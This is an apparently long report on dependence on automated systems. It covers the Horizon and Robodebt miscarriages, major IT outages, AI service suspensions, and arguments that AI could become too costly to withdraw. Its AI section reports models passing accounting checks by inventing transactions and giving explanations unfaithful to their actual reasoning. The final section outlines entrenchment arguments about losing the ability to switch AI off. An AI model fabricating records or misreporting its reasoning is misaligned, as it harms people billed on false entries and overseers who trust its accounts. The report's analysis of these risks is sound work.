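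Horizon created such a difference at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A branch received £8,000 in cash from another branch, and the user pressed a key to record it. The screen didn't close, so the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000 received, but only £8,000 had arrived, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A trial balance would not have found the error, because each of the four entries had equal debits and credits. Comparing the entries with the other branch's record of a single delivery would have revealed it immediately. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar cases going back to 2010.

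Horizon had many other faults, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this for years.

Counting the till was an independent check, since the cash existed outside the computer, but it could show only that the cash and Horizon's figure differed. To find out which was wrong, a sub-postmaster had to trace individual transactions, and Horizon gave branches only limited reports covering recent weeks. Fujitsu held the detailed logs, and the Post Office sometimes had to pay for extracts. Sub-postmasters also couldn't mark a shortfall as disputed on the screen and carry on trading. They had to pay, accept the debt, or declare that the cash was there when it wasn't. Many made the false declaration so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

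Post Office helpline staff often told callers that nobody else was having trouble. Automation bias may explain why an employee who knew only Horizon's figures believed them, but it doesn't explain the conduct of people who knew the figures could be wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites evidence to the public inquiry that the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster couldn't have seen and didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

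### How the courts treated the records

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended repealing the section in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have applied the common law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it worked.

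Sub-postmasters rarely got that far, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence they needed. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* calls the hurdle usually insurmountable and cites Seema Misra's trial as an example. Her defence hired a computer expert but never obtained Fujitsu's list of known errors. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Lee Castleton faced a civil claim, not a prosecution, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He defended himself in 2007, lost, and went bankrupt owing £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

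People dispute how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. It could still have mattered, since prosecutors don't need to mention what the court already assumes. But restoring section 69 might not have saved many defendants. Courts had allowed prosecutors to meet its requirement with evidence from an employee familiar with the computer, and Fujitsu's employees did testify that Horizon was sound. Disclosing the error records would probably have helped more.

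A court should also ask how often a shortfall has an innocent cause, rather than whether the computer generally works. Suppose that 12,000 branches close their accounts every month and 99.9 per cent of the accounts are right. The remaining 0.1 per cent would give 144 false shortfalls a year. If 50 sub-postmasters a year really stole money, there would be 194 shortfalls, and the software would have caused about three quarters of them. A court that knew only the 99.9 per cent figure might think guilt almost certain. To find out how often the cause is innocent, someone has to investigate shortfalls without assuming theft.

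### Convictions, compensation and reform by late 2026

More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, and around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Counts vary depending on which prosecutors they include. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

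The courts stopped treating the records as reliable only after 555 claimants combined their cases and found outside funding. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to stop the claimants from proving this, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that, or 80 per cent, went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal began quashing Horizon convictions in large numbers in 2021. After more than 100 successful appeals, Parliament passed a law in May 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions at once, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

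By 30 September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 people, an average of almost £124,000 each. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* adds that the schemes had settled 87 per cent of the claims received. People with overturned convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply. The government has also ordered an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. A 2024 report described in Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* found that one such program, Capture, was probably faulty too.

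The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covers the harm to people and finds that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By late November 2026, the inquiry had still not published the rest of the report, on who was responsible. The police were by then focusing on 15 suspects and preparing files for prosecutors. They had earlier hoped to finish those files by late 2027 or early 2028.

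Reform of the legal presumption has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It proposed that the reform cover accounts and other material that software generates, including AI output, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In September 2026, the web page for the call for evidence still showed no outcome.

Members of the House of Lords tried a faster route, an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. A court could then have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March 2026 after discussions with the minister, and that Lord Arbuthnot thought the minister would prefer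 to change the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became an Act without the amendment. Arbuthnot also wanted the civil courts covered, which would matter to someone in Castleton's position.

Successive governments have resisted reform because almost every criminal case now involves a computer, and proving that each one worked would cause delay. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their courts still function. The amendment would also avoid some of that delay, since prosecutors would have to prove reliability only when someone had reasonable grounds to challenge it.

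### How Robodebt turned correct records into false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency assessed benefits every fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

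Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $530 a fortnight for the second half. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming and reports this correctly, so she is entitled to the full $530. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,500, or $19,500. Averaging assigns $750 of this to every fortnight.

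| Each fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she really earned | $1,500 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $530 |
| Benefit due at the averaged income | not claimed | $205 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $325 |

The benefit due at $750 is $530 less half of $650, or $205, which is $325 less than the full benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would claim back 13 × $325, or $4,225, from someone who owed nothing. The agency often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the total to $4,647.50. The errors don't cancel out over the year, because although averaging also implies that she could have received $205 a fortnight while she was working, she gets no credit for benefits she didn't claim.

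The tax office's record correctly showed what she had earned in the year, and the welfare agency's record correctly showed that she had earned nothing while on benefit. The two differed because she had lost her job in the middle of the year. The scheme raised a debt based on the difference without checking for an explanation.

The agency had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff had done more to check the results, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency left that work to the person. It sent a letter asking for details of income from years earlier, and used the average if the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips. In practice, people had to prove that they didn't owe a debt, although the law required the agency to establish that they did.

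The government claimed about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million. In November 2019 it conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the rest. A class action added $112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

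In its July 2023 report, the royal commission led by Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from families of people who had killed themselves. It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal went to the Cabinet without that warning. Some people won at a tribunal. The department didn't appeal against those decisions, which avoided a public ruling that might have stopped the scheme. It kept sending letters to everybody else.

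### Why the errors lasted for years

Somebody could have checked both systems against outside records. A bank knew how much a customer had withdrawn at a Post Office counter, and an employer knew when a worker had left. The accused couldn't easily get those records, and in most cases the institutions that could get them didn't check them.

Disputing a record also cost individuals more than it cost the institution to insist on it. If the woman in the example needed 60 hours to find old payslips and go through an appeal, and valued her time at $25 an hour, contesting the debt would cost her $1,500. If her chance of success was below about 35 per cent, she would be better off paying the $4,225 she didn't owe. Fear of prosecution also pushed sub-postmasters towards paying money they didn't owe.

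An institution can mistake people's failure to dispute a debt for proof that they owe it. Suppose its system issues 1,000 debts, all false. If 800 people pay or don't reply, 200 dispute the debt and 150 of those win, the institution will record an error rate of 15 per cent. The system will appear even more accurate if the institution makes debts harder to dispute. The institution should therefore investigate a random sample of cases itself, including those in which people paid without complaint.

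Neither the Post Office nor the Australian government had much reason to question its automated accounts. The Post Office received the money that sub-postmasters paid to cover false shortfalls, and Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the Post Office noted the profit instead of asking why the figures didn't add up. The Australian government's 2015 budget included about $1.7 billion in expected savings from welfare checks. Admitting the error would have immediately cost both institutions money and cast doubt on every earlier case.

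### What changes with AI agents

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Robodebt's central error was a division by 26, so neither was AI in the modern sense. An office with an AI agent can still repeat what went wrong, because the agent's entries can also become the only detailed record, and the people affected may have no access to the files behind them. In AccountingBench, the year-long test of AI models on a company's books, models passed reconciliation checks by inventing transactions. Even without a software bug, a supplier or customer could receive a demand for money that looked properly supported but was based on an invented transaction.

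An AI agent's errors may be harder to correct all at once. Once a court had seen what was wrong with averaging, it was clear that hundreds of thousands of debts shared the flaw. An agent, by contrast, might misread a contract in one case and confuse two customers in another. The people affected would then have to contest their debts one at a time, and one person's win would do little to help the next.

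An agent can also explain an entry in plain English, which neither Horizon nor Robodebt could do, but the explanation may be false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation isn't evidence that the model worked that way.

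Explanations can make automation bias worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people were more likely to accept a model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation is therefore most useful when it directs the reader to something outside the model, such as a signed contract, and the reader opens it. Opening it matters because models sometimes cite the wrong document, as they did in FinBalance.

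An office can also use ordinary software to log every file the agent opened and every entry it posted, without relying on the agent's own account. In the law-firm example from APEX-Accounting, a reviewer with such a log could have seen that the model never opened the document it needed, however convincing its explanation sounded. People accused on the basis of an entry need access to the logs too. Horizon had logs, but they did the sub-postmasters little good while only Fujitsu and the Post Office could read them.

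Courts are still working out how to treat machine-generated evidence. In the United States, a proposed federal rule would have applied the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine output presented without an expert. The committee responsible sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics feared that only wealthy litigants could afford the specialists it would require. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a committee in Ontario has proposed that parties in civil cases disclose the AI system they used, how its developers trained it, and the prompts.

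AI could also make errors easier to dispute. A sub-postmaster with an AI agent and the full transaction logs might have found in minutes that one £8,000 delivery had been recorded four times, and a welfare claimant could have had an agent check the averaging and draft the appeal. The agent's claims would need checking, but the repeated entries would be easy to confirm once pointed out. This depends on the institution handing over the logs, which the Post Office could have done in 2000 without AI.

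## What breakdowns reveal about existing dependence

When a system fails, managers learn how much their organisation depends on it, including how many days it takes to get a substitute working and whether staff can do the work another way in the meantime. The best-documented breakdowns involve ordinary software rather than AI, but an office that lost an AI agent would face many of the same problems.

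### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire in a server room at the National Information Resources Service, a state data centre in Daejeon. The centre had recognised that batteries next to servers were a fire risk, and contractors were moving them to the basement. The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that the contractors had passed work to firms that weren't registered for electrical jobs, and that those firms hadn't fully cut the power (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026).

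A fire destroyed 96 Korean government systems. Operators shut down the rest of the building, which stopped all 709 systems housed there, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a government review. Officials first announced that 647 systems were down, and corrected the number two weeks later, after restoring the software that held the list.

Some offices went back to older methods. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that the industry ministry had to approve flights and hotels in writing for a team negotiating tariffs with the United States, because the government's intranet was down. People had to visit a local office to file a complaint. Bereaved families had to contact crematoriums one by one because they could no longer use the national booking site. At airports, immigration officers checked and typed in visitors' addresses themselves until 29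 September, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025).

The disease control agency lost the system through which doctors report infections. Within a day it had told doctors to telephone a hotline about the most dangerous diseases. For most of the others, which had too many cases for telephone and fax, it had set up an online form from the internet company Naver. The official system came back after 32 days. For the diseases where the agency compared the two sets of records, the official system eventually recorded 4,098 cases and the form had captured 3,913, or about 95 per cent. The form was also software, and staff could build it in a day only because Naver's computers were somewhere else.

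Most systems were down for much longer than the immigration form. The September figures come from Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* and its report from the day before. The October figure comes from The Korea Times (2025), and the last two figures come from the National AI Strategy Committee.

| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems working again |
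| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September | 3 | 62 |
| 30 September | 4 | 91 |
| 12 October | 16 | 260 |
| 14 November | 49 | 693 |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 |

News reports usually give the recovery time as 95 days, but only the slowest systems took that long. If engineers restored systems at a steady pace between these dates, the average system was down for about 24 days.

The order of repair also mattered. The postal bank, the resident register and the main public portal were back by the first Monday, and a vice minister said on the Tuesday that local offices were seeing little confusion. He had an interest in saying so, and he admitted that services for property sales and social security still had faults. The auditors found that the centre had no target times for recovery and began with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 systems that should have come first,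 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

Few of the systems had a working substitute. 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, reports from the same audit that only 54 of the 709 systems had any arrangement for disaster recovery, and that staff used just seven of those. Of 690 systems with backups, 237 had the backup in the same room as the original. When one government body asked in March 2024 for a standby version of a top-priority system, the centre replied that it couldn't build one until it had settled its policy. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, which staff could not restore because the storage service had no outside backup.

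The centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won. Academics working for the auditors estimated 351.1 billion won, including social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The higher figure is about $260 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, or $5 for each person in the country. That seems low for the loss of so many systems, though the essential services came back within days and much of the other work could wait. But such estimates depend heavily on how citizens' time is valued, and the lost files are hard to price.

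### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is an American company that passes medical claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers. The industry calls it a clearinghouse, though it forwards claims and doesn't net debts as the London bankers did. A hospital sends Change a file of claims in a standard format, and Change checks them for missing codes, sends each one to the right insurer, and returns the insurer's answer.

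On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted a large part of Change's systems. Hospital staff could still treat patients and write bills, but many could no longer send the bills to insurers. Their alternatives were to type claims into each insurer's website, mail paper forms, or sign up with a rival clearinghouse, which meant new connections and paperwork with many insurers.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* asked every American hospital about the effects between 9 and 12 March, and nearly 1,000 replied. Of these, 94 per cent had suffered financially and 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patients, often because insurers were slow to authorise treatment. The workarounds were labour-intensive, and according to Fierce Healthcare they were only somewhat successful for 81 per cent of hospitals and unsuccessful for another 11 per cent. Two thirds found it difficult to switch clearinghouses.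 The percentages are probably too high for hospitals as a whole, because most hospitals didn't answer, those in trouble had more reason to, and the association was pressing for emergency money for its members at the time.

The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that, among hospitals whose cash flow suffered, nearly 60 per cent put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Most of this money was delayed rather than lost. If a hospital couldn't send $1 million of claims a day for 30 days and then sent them all at once, the $30 million would arrive 15 days late on average, which would cost about $99,000 in interest at 8 per cent. If insurers refused one claim in 20 for missing a deadline, the hospital would lose another $1.5 million.

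A large hospital can borrow to cover a month's delay in payments, but a doctor with two employees may not be able to. More than 1,400 people, mostly from practices with ten or fewer doctors, answered the American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact*, an informal survey that ended in early April. Over half had used their own money to keep the practice going. UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change, eventually made more than $9 billion in interest-free loans to hospitals and doctors. These loans reduced the damage more than faster manual data entry could have.

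Pharmacies could send most claims again after about two weeks. Medical claims began to flow later in March, but UnitedHealth didn't finish restoring the clearinghouse until November. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, not counting hospitals' and doctors' losses.

The harm to each hospital varied with its cash reserves, its backup suppliers and how much it used Change, according to a later review by the American Hospital Association. A hospital that already sent some claims through a second company could send more that way the next morning. A hospital with no other connection depended on Change rather than merely relying on it, even if its billing clerks were just as skilled.

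### The malware attack on Maersk

In June 2017, the shipping company Maersk lost the use of most of its computers because of malware in an accounting program. Russian military hackers had hidden the malware, later known as NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, which many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that a Maersk office in Odessa had M.E.Doc on a single computer. The malware spread from there through the company's worldwide network within hours.

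Ships at sea kept sailing, but the company couldn't take bookings through its website, and 17 of its 76 port terminals were disrupted. Clerks at the gates couldn't tell which lorry should collect which container, so lorries queued outside. Staff then took bookings through personal email accounts and WhatsApp, kept lists in spreadsheets, and taped paper notes to containers.

Engineers found that the malware had wiped all but one copy of the directory that controls who may use the network. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. An employee carried it to Europe by plane. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. He said volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent in that time, and put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

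If Snabe's figure is right, people did four fifths of the work of a global shipping company without its main systems. A chairman describing his own company's recovery isn't a neutral source, and shipments booked before the attack would have kept volumes up for a while. Still, the staff clearly improvised well. They knew the customers and the routes because they had been making the decisions themselves and using computers to record them. Clerks who had spent five years approving an AI agent's bookings might have known much less. Without the power cut in Ghana, the company's staff would have had to improvise for far longer than ten days.

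### Cost and recovery time in six cases

Three other failures show how much the value of the delayed work matters. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines with the same fault recovered sooner. Delta had restarted many computers, but its crew-tracking program couldn't keep up with the changes, so the airline couldn't locate its crews quickly enough.

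Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and made no cars for more than five weeks. Its workers and machines were unharmed, but the company couldn't manage its parts, register its cars or pay its suppliers normally. The first systems it restored included those for invoices, spare parts and sales to dealers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated that some 5,000 organisations lost a total of £1.9 billion.

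Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to other firms, had a fault in October 2025 that lasted about 15 hours. Amazon said two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the address of an important database. The insurance analysts CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, which mainly shows how uncertain the cost is.

| Case | What stopped | How far people could replace it | Time to recover | Estimated cost |
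| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, 2025 | 709 government systems | Partly, with paper, visits and other software | 24 days on average, 95 for the last | $260 million, with social costs |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Medical claims and approvals | Partly, with much extra labour | Weeks for most services, nine months for the last | $3.1 billion to its owner alone |
| Maersk, 2017 | Bookings, terminals and email | Mostly, by the chairman's account | 10 days for the main systems | $250 million to $300 million |
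| Delta, 2024 | Office computers and crew tracking | Too slowly to keep flying on time | 5 days | About $500 million, by its own account |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Parts, invoices and production | Hardly at all in the factories | Over 5 weeks until production restarted | £1.9 billion across the economy |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Thousands of websites and apps | Most users waited | 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million, insured losses only |

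The costs in the table aren't directly comparable because each covers losses to different people or organizations. UnitedHealth counted the cost of its response and its lost business, but not other people's losses, such as a doctor's savings. Also, Delta was preparing to claim damages from CrowdStrike when it announced its figure.

In terms of W = vT + S, long outages weren't always the most expensive. Delta lost about $100 million a day, while South Korea's government lost about $11 million, even if the damage is divided by the average of 24 days. An airline can't sell an empty seat after the flight has left, but a government can usually issue a permit a week later. The government also doesn't lose citizens to a competitor, so its v is small even when the people waiting are badly inconvenienced.

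For the first few days of a breakdown, bookkeeping is more like permits than airline seats, because a firm can post last week's invoices tomorrow and lose almost nothing. Payroll can't be delayed nearly as long, because employees have rent to pay. To estimate v, an office could therefore list its tasks by how long each can wait before somebody is harmed, instead of dividing its yearly revenue by 365.

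S, the cost of the substitute, was also large. South Korea's government set aside 178.2 billion won for recovery, about half the auditors' estimate of the total damage, mostly for servers and storage. Of UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion in costs, about $2.2 billion went on its response and the rest was lost business. An organisation that counted only the interrupted work would have badly underestimated the cost in both cases.

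Skill explains less of the difference in T than one might expect. Delta's schedulers knew how to assign crews and hospital clerks knew how to write claims, but they were short of staff, connections or up-to-date records. Maersk's staff coped better partly because customers could reach them on WhatsApp and would accept bookings made that way. Even a skilled clerk has no similar workaround when an insurer accepts only electronic claims.

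### Interruptions to AI services

Nobody seems to have properly measured what offices do when an AI service stops. Most research on these failures covers the supplier's side. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents by their cause and by what fixed them. Microsoft's *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that the time needed to contain an incident differs markedly from that in other cloud services. Neither paper examines how the incidents affect customers' work, such as invoicing.

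On 12 June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, the US government banned foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The suspension could have shown how much users depended on the models, but nobody appears to have published figures on how many switched to another model, waited, or did the work themselves.

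Even with such figures, the suspension would reveal little about dependence, because customers had only a few days to build Fable 5 into their work. All of Anthropic's other models also stayed available (company statement, quoted in Willison, 2026), as did those of its competitors. An office could have returned on Saturday to the model it had used at the start of the week. The case does show that a supplier can lose the right to provide a model within hours, with no technical fault and no time for customers to prepare.

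Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service stayed blocked for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with programmers in other countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more people turned to tools that disguise a user's location. So some of them got round the ban instead of waiting or working without ChatGPT.

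Later work on the same ban reports less dramatic effects. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study in which losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, and less experienced programmers even did better. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, kept working during the ban, which may partly explain the result. Investors seem to have expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. That is a very large effect for a temporary ban that people could evade, so other news about those firms may have contributed. All this evidence dates from ChatGPT's first months, when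 few firms had rebuilt their work around it.

More recent evidence comes from share trading, which exchanges record minute by minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies with fresh news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower in five-minute periods when ChatGPT was down.

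Trading fell by 5.6 per cent, so more than 94 per cent of it continued. Some of the investors who kept trading never used ChatGPT, and others may have switched to a rival, so 94 per cent isn't the share of people who can trade without AI. The fall shows that some users stopped trading when ChatGPT went down, but not whether they couldn't decide without it or preferred to wait an hour. Investors can also postpone a trade more easily than an office can postpone its payroll.

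The closest look at what people do without AI comes from a very small study. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without language models and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Six were students and none was a bookkeeper. The researchers chose volunteers who scored high on a measure of dependence.

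The participants mostly coped by doing less. They put tasks off until the study was over, gave some up, and accepted rougher work, such as emails in imperfect English. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a nuisance, and a few found them more helpful than the AI. Others went back to search engines or worked late. Several understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves.

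One student told Oh and colleagues that she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment that week. She had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. The researchers therefore didn't observe her attempting the kind of task where she depended on AI most. Brief voluntary experiments will tend to miss the strongest dependence, because people can decline to take part when they can't manage without the tool.

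An accounting firm could measure this much better with its own records. For each hour that its AI supplier was down, it could count how many entries staff posted by hand, sent through another model, or left until the service returned. It could then compare the error rates. Records from a few dozen outages at several firms would be better evidence of dependence in bookkeeping than all the studies of programmers and investors.

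### Why outages are imperfect evidence

Most short outages make a system look easier to do without than it is. For example, the firm with 20,000 invoices a month receives about 1,000 each working day, but its two skilled clerks can process only 160 of them by hand.

| Working days without the AI agent | Invoices waiting | Hours to clear them by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2,520 | 252 |
| 20 | 16,800 | 1,680 |
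| 60 | 50,400 | 5,040 |

If the agent returns after three days, it can clear the 2,520 invoices overnight, and the suppliers may never notice. The manager might then overestimate how well the firm copes without the agent, because the clerks left most of the invoices until it came back. If the outage lasted 60 days, many suppliers would stop delivering.

People also make sacrifices in an emergency that they can't sustain. Maersk's staff worked through the night for days, and doctors spent their savings. Customers are patient with a company that has just been attacked, but they expect normal service by the next quarter. The clerks also start with accurate records from the day before the failure, which become less useful every week.

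A permanent withdrawal has a continuing cost that doesn't show up during an outage. Processing 20,000 invoices by hand takes 2,000 hours a month, which costs $60,000 at $30 an hour. The firm spends $13,600 a month when it uses the agent at 20 cents an invoice and has the two clerks review its work. Without the agent, it would pay another $46,400 a month, or about $557,000 a year, for as long as it had that many invoices. S for a permanent withdrawal must include this amount, even after the new clerks are in place and T is over.

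Accidents can also make withdrawal look worse than it would be with notice. The fire hit South Korea's ministries without warning, and it destroyed files as well as stopping programs. An attacker may steal records and leave damage that takes months to clean up. If the firm with two clerks knew six months ahead that it would lose its agent, it could hire and train ten or eleven more clerks, copy its records, and run both methods side by side for a month. It might then have almost no invoices waiting on the first day without the agent. The firm would still pay the extra $46,400 a month, but it would avoid most of the loss from interrupted work.

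Advance notice that a system will be removed helps only if people know what the system does for them. AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, planned the removal of its fixed-asset program but overlooked the function that recorded the tax differences. A sudden failure would have made the gap obvious sooner.

Famous breakdowns are also a biased sample. When a fallback works, there is usually no inquiry or news coverage, so the published cases come mostly from organisations that weren't ready. Deliberate tests avoid this problem. The National AI Strategy Committee describes how Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to see whether its standby centre takes over. The test also shows whether the company can meet its target of recovering within four hours.

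In nearly all these cases, people who worked "by hand" still had computers. Korean health officials used Naver's forms, Maersk's clerks used WhatsApp and spreadsheets, and hospital staff typed claims into insurers' websites. An office that lost only its AI agent would still have its ledger, email and bank connection, so its staff should find the work easier than Maersk's clerks did in 2017, if enough of them still know what to enter.

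## Whether AI could be withdrawn from administration, and what keeps a way back

An office can switch off an AI agent in minutes by cancelling a subscription or revoking a password. Some writers on AI safety argue that this will no longer be a real option once enough administration runs on AI, because switching it off will do more damage than anyone will accept.

### The argument that stopping becomes too costly

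*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a progression in which AI systems first write emails and handle administrative tasks, then supervise whole departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. In this account, businesses that run at AI's pace need more AI to keep up, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which a country could not switch off without immense disruption. The passage is a short part of a paper on national security and offers no measurements.

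Duncan Sabien argues in an essay for MIRI that shutting down a system much of the world uses would require wide agreement, and that no authority has the trust of both left and right, or of Europe, Russia and China. Sabien also argues that people's idea of an acceptable standard changes. A hospital might use AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100. If it later proposed to remove the AI, most people would see this as letting 100 more patients die every week, even though saving 100 was normal a year earlier.

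Everyone who benefits from a system has a reason to oppose its removal. A ministry might want to stop using AI for benefit payments, but claimants need their money on time, the supplier wants its fee, and the treasury has already spent the savings. People who say "we" can always switch AI off rarely say which of these groups would decide.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, firms and students who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill, so a shortage of bookkeepers could begin before AI is good enough to replace them. They also describe why governments might adopt AI: it could make administration cheaper and more consistent, and it doesn't refuse orders on grounds of conscience as an official might. If a state later came to raise most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to citizens who wanted AI removed.

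Together, these writers' arguments have five premises.

| | Premise | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offices hand administrative tasks to AI because it is cheaper or faster | Observed, though most firms still have people check the work |
| 2 | They lose the staff, skills and procedures that could replace it | Observed with older software at single firms, such as AccComp. A forecast for AI agents |
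| 3 | Volumes and other organisations' systems adjust until the old method can't cope | Observed for computers, as in share trading. A forecast for AI |
| 4 | The cost of stopping rises until it exceeds the harm people expect from carrying on | Forecast |
| 5 | The people who would have to agree to stop can't do so in time, or no longer have the power | Forecast |

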